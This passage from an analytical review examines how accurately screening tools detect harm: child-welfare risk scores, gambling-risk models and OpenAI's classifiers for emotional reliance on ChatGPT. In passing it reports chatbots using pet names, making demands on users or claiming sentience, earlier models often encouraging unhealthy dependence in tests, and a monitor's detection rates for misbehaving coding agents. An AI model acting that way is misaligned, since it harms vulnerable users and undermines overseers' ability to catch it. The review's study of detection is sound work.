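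The county can't observe maltreatment directly, but it knows which children it has removed, so removal serves as a proxy for maltreatment. A child whose abuse nobody discovers therefore counts as safe, and a child removed without good reason counts as a correct prediction. If officials have treated some families more harshly than others, the software's predictions will repeat that pattern.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince evaluated the tool for the county in 2019 and found that call screeners became somewhat better at choosing which cases to investigate. Critics have focused on fairness. Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that poor families look riskier because they rely more on public services, which generate records. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated that if workers had followed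 the score alone, the shares of Black and white children investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points. Workers who could overrule the score had reduced the gap to 9 points. The tool also has an easier task than a checklist, since it ranks only families that someone has already called about.

### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot company is in some ways better placed than a hospital to detect harm, because it may have months of a user's messages, while a nurse has only a few minutes with a child. It can look for the slow, repeated pattern that Schouten and colleagues thought a GP could never see in one visit. It can also draw a random sample of unflagged users with almost no effort, although their privacy is an obstacle. The equivalent step was the hardest part of Sittig and colleagues' study to organise.

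Any company that publishes a sensitivity figure should say how it checked the users it did not flag. If it reviewed only flagged accounts, or only those and accounts that drew complaints, the Dutch results suggest the figure could be double the true sensitivity or more. Using a base rate from another population is just as risky, as the gap between 2% and 0.07% shows.

A chatbot company has no one who can find out whether a flag was right. When the Dutch child abuse agency receives a report, it interviews the child, the parents, the school and the family doctor. No organisation does this for someone who may be too attached to a chatbot. Experts hired by the company would have to rely mostly on the same messages that triggered the flag, which could lead to incorporation bias.

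Companies also usually have no equivalent of the doctor who examines a flagged child before any report is made, so false alarms that a hospital resolves in a few minutes could get further before anyone corrects them.

People may also change their behaviour once they know about the screening. Hoytema van Konijnenburg and colleagues suggest that abusive parents may avoid hospitals that examine every child. A chatbot user who expects to be flagged can avoid it more easily, by opening an account with another company or no longer confiding in the chatbot.

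Even a proper investigating agency might not be able to determine whether a person's relationship with a chatbot is harmful. The Dutch paediatricians agreed about inflicted injuries, where they had a fracture or bruise to explain and a definite event to reconstruct, but they could not agree about neglect, which depends on degree and on what a child ought to have. Most of the harm people fear from chatbots, such as lapsed friendships and growing isolation, is more like neglect than inflicted injury.

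## Detecting problem gambling from betting records

Online gambling companies have been trying to infer dependence from their customers' behaviour for longer than any other kind of platform. They record every deposit, bet, win and withdrawal, which gives them a customer's whole history with the company rather than the single visit a nurse with a checklist has to work from. Gambling disorder is also an established diagnosis, and researchers can use questionnaires to ask directly about its harms. Problem gambling should therefore be at least as easy to detect from platform records as any other harmful relationship with a platform.

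Problem gambling is also common enough among online gamblers to make detection easier. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 1.4% of adults worldwide are problem gamblers, compared with about 16% of those who play online casino games or slots. The Australian Institute of Family Studies puts the share at 21.4% among Australians who regularly bet online on sports or races.

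The first models used data from the loyalty cards that gamblers inserted into machines at physical casinos. Online accounts made tracking much easier. *Online Problem Gambling* describes an early study that grouped 530 sports bettors at the operator bwin by their first month of betting. In the group that looked riskiest, 70% later closed their accounts or asked the company to block them. By 2017 the consultancy PwC had used the records of about 10,000 British customers to combine 22 markers into a risk score, and it concluded that the industry could already detect problem gamblers accurately. Ghaharian and colleagues count at least 40 academic studies since gambling moved online, and cite a review that found 11 commercial systems.

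### From bets to a risk score

Most systems look for signs that a customer has lost control, and the classic sign is chasing losses. A gambler who loses everything in the account and deposits more to win it back produces a recognisable pattern in the betting records.

| Signal | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Repeated deposits | Deposits per session, or three deposits within 12 hours |
| Chasing losses | A deposit less than an hour after a bet; changes in bet size, odds and the time between bets |
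| Emptying the account | Share of sessions that end with less than €5 left |
| Rising or erratic stakes | Variation in the amount bet per session or per week |
| Night play | Bets placed during the night |
| Cancelled withdrawals | The customer takes back a withdrawal before it reaches the bank |
| Use of protective tools | Changes to spending limits, earlier requests to be blocked |

To build a model, researchers take customers whose status they already know, or think they know, and reduce each one's recent activity to a list of numbers. Software then finds the weights that best separate problem gamblers from everyone else. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the score is

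P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where the x's are the customer's numbers and the b's are the weights. P lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the customer is a problem gambler. A weight of 0.7 on deposits per session, for example, would mean that each extra deposit roughly doubles the odds. Random forests, another common method, combine the results of many decision trees and can pick up interactions, such as frequent deposits that matter only at night. Whatever the method, the operator chooses a cut-off and the system flags everyone above it.

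### Who counts as a problem gambler

Voluntary self-exclusion, in which a customer asks the company to block them for a set period, is the easiest outcome to train a model on. Companies in most regulated markets must offer it, so they have thousands of dated examples.

Voluntary self-exclusion is a poor proxy for problem gambling. *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling* (Catania and Griffiths, 2021) examined 7,732 customers of the operator Unibet who had blocked themselves for six months. About 19% had gambled there for less than 24 hours, and half had registered within the previous week. These customers had little time to develop a problem at Unibet, though some may have brought one from another site.

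Many problem gamblers never exclude themselves, and many people who do are not problem gamblers. *Using Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2024) cites a French study in which 31% of problem gamblers had taken a temporary exclusion at some point, compared with 4% of other players. In a European casino study the figures were 46% and 12%. About 26% of the casino players were problem gamblers, so roughly 43% of those who excluded themselves were not problem gamblers. *Markers of Risk*, a study from the Dutch gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, gives the same two reasons for preferring other measures to self-exclusion.

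The usual alternative is the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which has nine questions about the past year. One is "Have you borrowed money or sold anything to get money to gamble?" Others ask about stress or anxiety, financial trouble at home, and trying to win back losses. Each answer scores from 0 (never) to 3 (almost always), for a maximum of 27. A total of 0 means no problem, 1–2 low risk, 3–7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. The answers are self-reported, and no clinician confirms the result. Even so, the PGSI is a better reference standard than most of the chatbot questionnaires, because several of its questions are about harm.

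Only a self-selected minority of customers answer the problem gambling questionnaire, and some of those don't read it. Hopfgartner and colleagues had answers from 6,352 online casino players in Britain, Spain and Canada. Suspiciously many scored the maximum of 27, apparently by choosing the last option every time. The researchers dropped everyone who finished in under a minute, which left 1,743. Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, applied the same rule to 2,130 players on a North American site and kept 1,611. A 30-second minimum would have kept 2,069, and a 90-second minimum only 378. Some such rule is probably necessary, but an operator has to score all its customers, including those who rushed and the far larger number who never answered.

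### How accurate the scores are

Two other studies link accounts to PGSI answers. *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* (Murch, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) tested models on customers of Quebec's public gambling site in 2019 and again in 2022. *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (Heirene, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed customers of two Australian betting sites. All figures below are for a PGSI score of 8 or more, and those with an asterisk are calculated from other published results.

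| Study | Players | Base rate | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murch, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019 sample | 9,145 | 12% | 0.83 | 82% | 72% | 29%* |
| Heirene and colleagues | 1,470 | 16–20%* | 0.75 | 65–76% | 71–84% | 33–50% |
| Auer and Griffiths | 963 | 17% | 0.79 | 52% | 70%* | 23% |
| Hopfgartner and colleagues, country left out of training | 1,743 | 27% | 0.61–0.66 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

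The Quebec model is the most sensitive of these. Out of 1,000 customers like those in the 2019 sample, about 120 would be problem gamblers, and the model would flag 98 of them. It would also flag about 245 others, so it would flag about a third of all customers. The 12% rate of problem gambling in that sample may not hold for all customers, because the sample included only people who chose to take part. If the rate among all customers were 5%, only 13% of the customers it flagged would be problem gamblers.

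Hopfgartner and colleagues suspect that the model had an easy task, because anyone who had placed a single bet in the previous 12 months could take part. The model may partly have learned to tell active customers from dormant ones. The results in 2022 were almost identical, at 82% and 74%, which suggests that such models keep working, although *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a systematic review, notes that customers' behaviour had shifted in the meantime and that the team had to reset the cut-offs to restore the original performance.

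Auer and Griffiths left out customers who played only the lottery, because a model would otherwise mostly learn that lottery players are safe. They trained five models on 80% of the remaining players and tested them on the other 20%, about 193 people. Their results for logistic regression are consistent with a test group containing 29 problem gamblers, in which the model flagged 65 people, 15 of whom were problem gamblers. Flagging 65 people at random would have found about ten. The model caught about half of the problem gamblers, but its reported AUC was 0.79, and a model with that AUC would normally catch more than 70% at the same rate of false alarms. With only 29 cases, either the AUC or the share caught could be far from its true value.

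The same test shows why accuracy, the share of all customers classified correctly, is a bad way to judge these systems. One of the five models was 83% accurate but found only one of the 29 problem gamblers. A model that flagged nobody would have been 85% accurate. Ghaharian and colleagues collected vendors' claims of accuracy above 80%, at 87% and above 90%, but there is no shared benchmark for comparing them. The researchers point out that a comparison would require knowing how each vendor defined risk and how common it was among the customers tested.

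To test whether a model works in a country missing from its training data, Hopfgartner and colleagues trained five types of model on players from two countries and tested them on players from the third. The best AUC was 0.66 for Canada, 0.64 for Britain and 0.61 for Spain. When the training data included some players from the country being tested, the best AUCs rose to 0.72, 0.70 and 0.65. These are generous estimates, because the researchers picked the best of five models after seeing the results. For Canada, which supplied only 105 players, the AUCs of the five models trained on all three countries ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.72. Some of the patterns the models rely on do seem to apply abroad, but a company that bought a model because of its results elsewhere could find that it performs worse on its own customers.

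The models also often misclassify people in the middle of the scale, whom an operator needs to find if it wants to step in early. Auer and Griffiths describe a French study of poker players and sports and horse-race bettors, in which a model correctly classified 85% of problem gamblers and 84% of those with no problem, but only 24% of low-risk players and 12% of those at moderate risk.

More data of the same kind may not help much. Heirene and colleagues found that six months of betting records predicted problem gambling no better than 30 days. Adding one survey answer, about how satisfied customers were with their gambling, helped much more, raising the AUC from 0.75 to 0.84. Also adding how many betting accounts they held raised it to 0.85. However, the customers gave these answers to researchers, and might be less frank with a company that could restrict their accounts.

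Whether such error rates are acceptable depends partly on what gamblers think of them. For *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), Murch, French and Kairouz showed 107 Canadian online gamblers charts of 36 imaginary detection systems. The systems that participants were likely to consider ready for use had an average sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 69%. Most published models fell short of that standard. But the researchers deliberately designed the charts not to indicate how common problem gambling was. At Quebec's rate of 12%, a system that just met the standard would be wrong about three of every four people it flagged, and participants might have been less willing to accept it had they known this.

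### What operators do with a flag

Auer and Griffiths list Britain, Germany, Spain, Sweden, Denmark and Ontario among the places that require online operators to assess their customers' risk. In many jurisdictions a high score triggers set measures, such as an end to marketing and bonuses or a bar on certain products. Losing some promotional offers does little harm to a customer flagged by mistake, so even a PPV of 25% may be good enough. Heirene and colleagues similarly advise operators to use the scores to offer proportionate support and not to label anyone a problem gambler.

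Regulators also punish missed cases. In March 2025 the UK Gambling Commission fined Corbett Bookmakers £686,070, partly because it had failed to identify a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days as at risk. Such fines give operators good reason to set a low cut-off and flag more people. But Ghaharian and colleagues warn that flagging nearly everyone could undermine trust in the programme and push customers to other sites.

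Regulators in the UK and Spain have recently moved towards common rules for operators. The UK is phasing in financial checks on high-spending customers, with loss thresholds that depend on age (Evans, 2026, *Gambling Commission confirms phased financial risk assessments launch*). Spain wants every operator to run the same 48-variable model. After a data protection review, it reopened its consultation until 22 October 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Spain Reopens Consultation on the 48-Variable Algorithm*). A single model would make flags comparable across companies and stop operators from choosing whichever system flags the fewest of their best customers. But it would have to work on sites with very different games and customers, which existing models do only moderately well.

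Some evidence suggests that messages change players' behaviour. Auer and Griffiths summarise earlier work, much of it their own, in which players spent less after receiving personal messages about rising expenditure, heavy losses, night-time play or chasing. Players also spent less after setting a limit and after a message told them they had reached it. In another study, about 38% of players who read a message suggesting that they withdraw some of a large win did so the same day. Auer works for Neccton, a company that sells player-monitoring software, so independent replication would be valuable.

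These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that flagging helps. People who choose to set a limit may already have decided to cut down, and few customers use such tools. The studies also measured spending on only one site, so they would count a customer who moved to a competitor as a success. Lower spending doesn't necessarily mean less harm. A stronger test would randomly assign flagged customers to receive a message or not, and compare their PGSI scores some months later. Even blocking an account may only postpone the problem. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* cites a study in which people who returned after excluding themselves spent as much as before.

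### Money lost and hours spent

Screening for harm is easier in gambling than in chatbot use because losing money is itself a harm, the operator records the exact amount, and it can be compared with the customer's income. *Development of lower-risk guidelines for online sports and race betting in Australia* (Heirene, Chandrakumar and colleagues, 2026) could therefore propose that people deposit no more than 2% of their household's pre-tax income a month. Time spent with a chatbot is not in itself a harm, although heavy users of ChatGPT report more dependence.

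Hopfgartner and colleagues found that total deposits alone identified problem gamblers no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. Problem gamblers had deposited less on average over the month than other players (€524 against €708), although that difference could have been due to chance. The harm a loss does depends partly on the customer's income, which operators seldom know. Given how poorly deposits identified problem gamblers, a chatbot company should expect total hours of use to be an even weaker sign of harm.

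Long sessions were no better a sign of problem gambling. In the same study, problem gambling was associated with shorter average sessions, although other research has linked it to longer ones. Milton and colleagues also found that session length did not distinguish young adults who felt dependent on chatbots. The more useful gambling signals, such as repeated deposits, emptying the account or asking to be blocked, suggest a struggle for control. A chatbot company could look for comparable behaviour, such as users who repeatedly delete and reinstall the app, or who say goodnight and return within minutes. It would still have to check these signals against a measure of harm, as gambling researchers did with the PGSI. They needed years of that work to learn that their most obvious signal was nearly useless.

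Gambling models also benefit from a much higher base rate. Suppose a chatbot company had a test as good as the Quebec model, and 0.15% of its users were real cases. Out of 100,000 users, the test would correctly flag 123 and wrongly flag about 27,800, or about 226 false alarms for every correct flag. Such a test is tolerable for an online casino but would be unusable for a general assistant, except perhaps to choose who sees a very mild reminder.

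Chatbot companies have the user's own words, which casinos mostly lack. Ghaharian and colleagues explain that time spent gambling may be a harmless hobby for one person and an escape from distress for another, and that an operator cannot tell which from the bets. People do tell chatbots that they have stopped seeing friends or can't sleep. Gambling researchers are also interested in such material, and *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models* (2023) examines what gamblers write in online communities. The gain that Heirene and colleagues got from a single question about satisfaction also suggests that a person's own account can add a lot to a record of their behaviour.

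But everyone in the Australian survey answered the same question, whereas chatbot users mention whatever is on their minds. Some don't mention friends because they have none left, and others because they only wanted help with a spreadsheet.

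## OpenAI's classifiers for emotional reliance on ChatGPT

A language model can look for signs of trouble in far more conversations than people could read. OpenAI began testing this with the MIT Media Lab in late 2024. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how software labelled more than three million conversations for signs of emotion. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations, and the software kept only its labels.

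The researchers wanted to study affective use, meaning turning to a chatbot out of emotional need, such as for comfort or company. They did not design the software to flag individual users. But they published the exact instructions they gave it, so readers can see how it assigns labels and where it could go wrong.

### From conversations to messages

The system, EmoClassifiersV1, has 25 classifiers. Each one is a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five of them screen whole conversations, and the other 20 are more specific.

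| What the classifier reads | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 5 | Loneliness; vulnerability; problematic use; self-esteem; potentially dependent |
| A user's message | 12 | Prefers the chatbot to people; distress when it is unavailable; fear of addiction |
| A chatbot's message | 6 | Pet names; demands on the user; claims to be sentient |
| A user's message and the reply | 2 | Relationship titles such as "girlfriend"; questions about private matters |

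Suppose a user writes that ChatGPT is easier to talk to than their friends. The model first answers the five screening questions about the conversation. The "potentially dependent" screen checks whether the conversation suggests dependence on the model for emotional support or validation. Each of the 20 specific classifiers belongs to one or more screens. The software runs a classifier only if at least one of its screens is positive, and otherwise records a "no".

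If the conversation passes the screen, the model checks each message, using the earlier messages as context. The "Prefer Chatbot" classifier would probably catch this user's remark, because its instructions include an almost identical sentence as an example. A classifier marks the whole conversation if even one message is positive. The researchers then calculate what share of each user's conversations each classifier marked.

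The screens save a lot of computing, since most conversations contain little emotion. But they also reduce sensitivity, as two-stage tests usually do, because a conversation the first stage misses never reaches the second. For example, the first stage might miss someone who mentions halfway through a long question about tax that they have nobody else to talk to. Both stages also rely on the same words, so the second will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

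The instructions tell the model to ignore the content of any story the user wants help writing, which should prevent false alarms about most novelists. They don't mention role-play, in which a user may speak as a character for weeks.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against "a small set of internal conversation examples". They don't give the size of the set or report sensitivity or specificity for any classifier. They expect the classifiers to make some mistakes, and they present the results as descriptive statistics about users' conversations, not as a precise account of any one interaction. They later wrote an expanded set of 53 classifiers, each with its own validation examples, but published no accuracy figures for those either.

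### Why long conversations set off more classifiers

If one message is enough to mark a conversation, long conversations are more likely to be marked wrongly, as Phang and colleagues point out. Each message is another chance for error. If a classifier wrongly marks 1% of messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly mark about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't.

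The researchers tested a correction. Instead of asking whether a conversation contains any positive message, they asked how likely a random sample of its messages would be to include one:

score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

N is the number of messages the classifier checked, m is the number it marked, and K is the number of messages in a standard conversation. C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. Conversations shorter than K messages keep their ordinary score of 0 or 1. With K set at 10, a 100-message conversation scores 0.10 instead of 1 if one message is marked, and 0.98 if 30 are marked.

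The correction works well against scattered errors, but it treats a single sincere message the same way. A user who says once in a hundred messages that they couldn't cope without the chatbot also scores 0.10. This is reasonable for studying habits, but it could miss people in trouble.

When the researchers applied the correction to their trial data, the heaviest users still set off the classifiers most often, but by a smaller margin. They reported uncorrected scores everywhere else. The model judged each of the three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations in a single pass, so errors would not have added up in quite the same way, though the model could still misread more in a longer one.

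### Survey answers and the most emotional tenth

Phang and colleagues focused on people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, with a random sample of other voice users. Every classifier flagged power users' conversations more often, in some cases more than twice as often.

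The two groups differed much less in their answers to a survey, which 1,743 power users and 2,333 others completed. Power users were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend or to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and most people in both groups did neither. Heavy use was therefore much more strongly associated with emotional language than with how people regarded the chatbot.

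The emotional language came mostly from a few people. The researchers looked at about 6,000 power users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. The typical user triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of conversations, if at all. The top tenth of users triggered them regularly, and a handful did so in more than half of their conversations. These 6,000 were already among the heaviest voice users, so the share of all ChatGPT users who trigger the classifiers regularly is presumably much smaller. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for affection may not be the same people as the top tenth for loneliness.

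This lopsided pattern is encouraging for detection because outliers are easier to pick out, but it shows only that these users talk differently. To check whether the labels matched anything outside the conversations, Phang and colleagues compared them with survey answers from about 400 users. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations marked by the five screens. They also expressed more affection, sought more support and more often spoke of the chatbot as if it were human.

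This is some evidence that the classifiers pick up a real difference between users, but some of the agreement is to be expected. The classifier for alleviating loneliness counts calling the chatbot a friend as an indicator, so it and the survey to some extent measured the same thing. The 400 respondents were also volunteers who had answered a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode was at first available only in the mobile app.

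More importantly, a user who considers ChatGPT a friend may be well. The survey also asked whether using ChatGPT had changed people's desire to interact with others, which comes closer to measuring harm, but the researchers draw no conclusion about how the classifiers' results compared with those answers. They acknowledge that their findings don't clearly connect specific features of a conversation with the harms that other researchers fear.

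The researchers also fitted a straight line to the daily share of marked conversations for each power user with at least 14 days of use. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. A rising share might be a better signal than a high one, since it could mean that someone is becoming more reliant on ChatGPT. But it could also reflect something else in the person's life, such as a divorce, and the researchers say they did not know enough about users' lives to tell the difference.

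### What a four-week trial found about daily use

The second part of the project was a randomised trial, which let the researchers ask participants directly about their lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of these, 981 completed the study.

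The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of ChatGPT, which used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also gave each person one of three tasks: discussing a set personal topic each day, discussing a set impersonal topic each day, or talking about anything they liked. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

For the main results, the researchers used regression to estimate how each of four final questionnaire scores varied with daily time on ChatGPT among people who had started with the same score.

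| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | 1.20 | +0.04 |

People who spent longer on ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, and reported more problematic use. All four associations were statistically significant, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which reports on a separate trial, notes that they were small.

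A small association can matter across millions of people but still be a poor way to identify the individuals affected. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between total time spent using ChatGPT and the change in how much people socialised, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. Suppose a company flagged the 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most, to find the 10% whose socialising had declined most. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 18% of the flags would be correct, compared with 10% if it flagged people at random.

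Although the trial was randomised, it doesn't show that time on ChatGPT caused any of this, because the researchers assigned the version and the task but participants decided how long to talk. People who socialised less at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more. On average, participants were a little less lonely and a little less sociable at the end of the month than at the start, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

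Most participants also used ChatGPT lightly. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Scores for dependence and problematic use stayed near the bottom of their scales. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot.

Classifiers that look for emotional language may miss dependent users whose conversations are impersonal. Participants who discussed personal topics scored lower on dependence and problematic use than those who could talk about anything, though they were also lonelier. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater emotional dependence. Fang and colleagues describe a "technology-dependent" pattern of frequent requests for advice, explanations and ideas, with little emotion on either side. The young adults in Milton and colleagues'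 survey similarly associated dependence with turning to a chatbot for everything. EmoClassifiersV1 would probably miss such users at the first stage.

The trial also provided a rough check of the classifiers against questionnaires. Participants who were lonelier or socialised less at the start triggered them more often. Phang and colleagues saw no similar pattern for early scores on emotional dependence and problematic use, even though two of the five classifiers have nearly the same names as those measures. The check was weak because few participants had high scores, but it suggests that the classifiers were better at identifying lonely people than dependent ones.

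Longer studies are harder to run. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. The researchers adjusted statistically for the 63% who didn't return, but their well-being at follow-up is unknown.

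### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

In an October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment. The company had more than 400 million weekly users early that year, according to Phang and colleagues, and 0.15% of 400 million is 600,000 people. The number has probably grown since. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) put ChatGPT's monthly users at more than a billion, although a monthly count is larger than a weekly one.

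OpenAI's guidelines for emotional reliance distinguish healthy engagement from concerning use, such as when a person shows signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. This definition is sensible because it requires some harm to the user as well as a strong feeling. But the user's messages may not reveal that harm. The published percentage refers only to heightened attachment, and OpenAI doesn't say whether a user had to show signs of harm to be counted.

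OpenAI also doesn't say how many flagged messages it takes to count a user, but its two percentages give a hint. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, flagging 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users works out at about four flagged messages for each flagged user. The flagged messages would then be clustered among certain people, which could happen because those people are really attached to ChatGPT or because the classifier keeps misreading them.

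In a footnote, OpenAI writes, "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." That is a reasonable choice, but the company doesn't say how many it tolerated.

The post's one measure of agreement comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of the model's responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. They did not judge whether users were too attached to ChatGPT, so their agreement is not evidence about the 0.15% figure.

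Even on that task, the clinicians agreed only modestly. If they approved of half the responses, their agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. That is lower than the 0.65 that McBain and colleagues' two readers reached when judging whether a conversation concerned mental health. There is little reason to expect clinicians to agree more closely about the state of a person they know only from a few messages.

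### What 0.15% can mean

OpenAI calls the 0.15% an estimate from an "initial analysis" but doesn't say whether it is the share of users its software flagged or a figure adjusted for the software's mistakes. If it is the share flagged, the true prevalence could be well above or below it.

A flag rate has two parts, the real cases that the test catches and the unaffected people it flags by mistake. With f for the flag rate and p for the true prevalence,

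f = sens × p + (1 − spec) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (f + spec − 1) / (sens + spec − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade text.

OpenAI's test flags 1,500 in every million weekly users, or 0.15%. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. It would then wrongly flag about 0.1% of all users and correctly flag the other 0.05%. Since that 0.05% would be 80% of the real cases, the true prevalence would be about 0.06%. The table shows what other error rates would imply for a million weekly users.

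| Specificity | Sensitivity | True prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 80% | 0% | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 0% |
| 99.9% | 80% | 0.06% | 501 | 999 | 125 | 33% |
| 99.95% | 80% | 0.125% | 1,001 | 499 | 250 | 67% |
| 100% | 80% | 0.19% | 1,500 | 0 | 375 | 100% |
| 99.95% | 20% | 0.50% | 1,003 | 497 | 4,010 | 67% |

A raw flag rate of 0.15% means that specificity must be at least 99.85%, because if it were lower, the false alarms alone would exceed 0.15%. Specificity would be 99.85% if every flag were wrong and 100% if every flag were right. Any test that flags very few people has a high specificity, and one that flagged 0.15% of users at random would also reach 99.85%. The high minimum is therefore not impressive, even though the best checklist for child maltreatment had a specificity of only 98%.

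The two rows with 99.95% specificity show that, once the flag rate is known, sensitivity has almost no effect on the PPV but a very large effect on how many people the test misses. With a sensitivity of 20%, true prevalence would be over three times the published figure.

Researchers have found both kinds of error when using language models to label text. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers content with a true prevalence of 0.1%, where a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positive labels wrong and inflates the measured prevalence by 90%. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the model checking the agents' work caught only about a fifth of certain kinds of defect. The study concludes that a near-zero defect rate from such a checker gives no information about how common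 the defects are.

The correction also requires error rates that hold for ordinary traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* explains that conveniently chosen test examples can give the wrong rates if the software makes more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others. A company that tested its classifier on obvious declarations of love and obvious requests for recipes would overestimate both sensitivity and specificity.

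OpenAI does not appear to have published the sensitivity or specificity behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table is closest to the truth. The company could narrow it down by having clinicians assess only about 100 randomly chosen flagged users. The margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell a PPV of one third from one of two thirds.

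Measuring how many real cases the test misses would take far more work. In the row with 99.95% specificity and 80% sensitivity, about one in 4,000 unflagged users is a real case, so a random sample of 20,000 unflagged users would contain about five. Evaluators can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from users who were nearly flagged and weighting the results to match the whole population.

Even the corrected figure would be only the prevalence of messages that clinicians find worrying, because there is still no reference standard for harm.

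### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has reported many more figures on emotional reliance since October 2025, mostly in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Nearly all of these figures describe how the model behaves. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an August version of the model complied with OpenAI's rules against encouraging unhealthy dependence in 50.7% of test conversations, and the October version did so in 97.6%. OpenAI built the test from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

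OpenAI made the tests harder in later system cards. In April 2026, its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described long conversations with simulated users who adapt to the model's replies, which is closer to how dependence might develop. A card for the GPT-Live voice models reports that the emotional reliance score on artificial prompts improved from 0.72 for the older voice mode to 0.91. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported better results on emotional reliance for users under 18, who have stricter rules. OpenAI cautions that the scores for teenagers are not estimates of how often such behaviour occurs.

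A model that scores 0.976 may well be safer for someone who is already dependent, but the score doesn't measure how many people are dependent. OpenAI does not appear to have updated its estimate of 0.15% or explained how it reached that figure.

The GPT-5.5 card comes closest to measuring real use. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had it write new replies to a broadly representative set of past conversations, then used software to label the replies. From these labels, the company estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of replies might break its rules on harassment. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases. The estimates are percentages of replies, so they can't show how many users are affected.

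The same card shows that OpenAI can publish accuracy figures, because it includes them for a monitor that detects misbehaviour by the company's own coding agents. The monitor caught 97.6% of cases in a set of 21 transcripts that staff had labelled as serious, but only 69% in a set of 63 borderline ones. Both sets are small, but OpenAI has released nothing as informative about the accuracy of its count of attached users. Emotional reliance probably has many more borderline cases than clear ones, so a similar drop in the detection rate would matter a great deal.

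### Counting users and singling them out

A classifier can be good enough to estimate how common a problem is and still be too unreliable to act on in individual cases. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are too attached, and that a classifier catches 1,200 of them and wrongly flags 300 others. It flags 1,500 people in total, so its estimate of prevalence is exactly right, because the 300 false flags offset the 300 missed cases. But one flag in five is wrong, and the classifier misses one case in five.

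False alarms can hide a change in prevalence even across a whole population. Suppose that OpenAI improves ChatGPT so much that true prevalence halves. With the test that has a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 80%, the flag rate would fall only from 0.15% to 0.125%, or by about 17%, because the number of false alarms would stay the same. The company might conclude that the improvement had done little. OpenAI also expects its definitions and methods to change, and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

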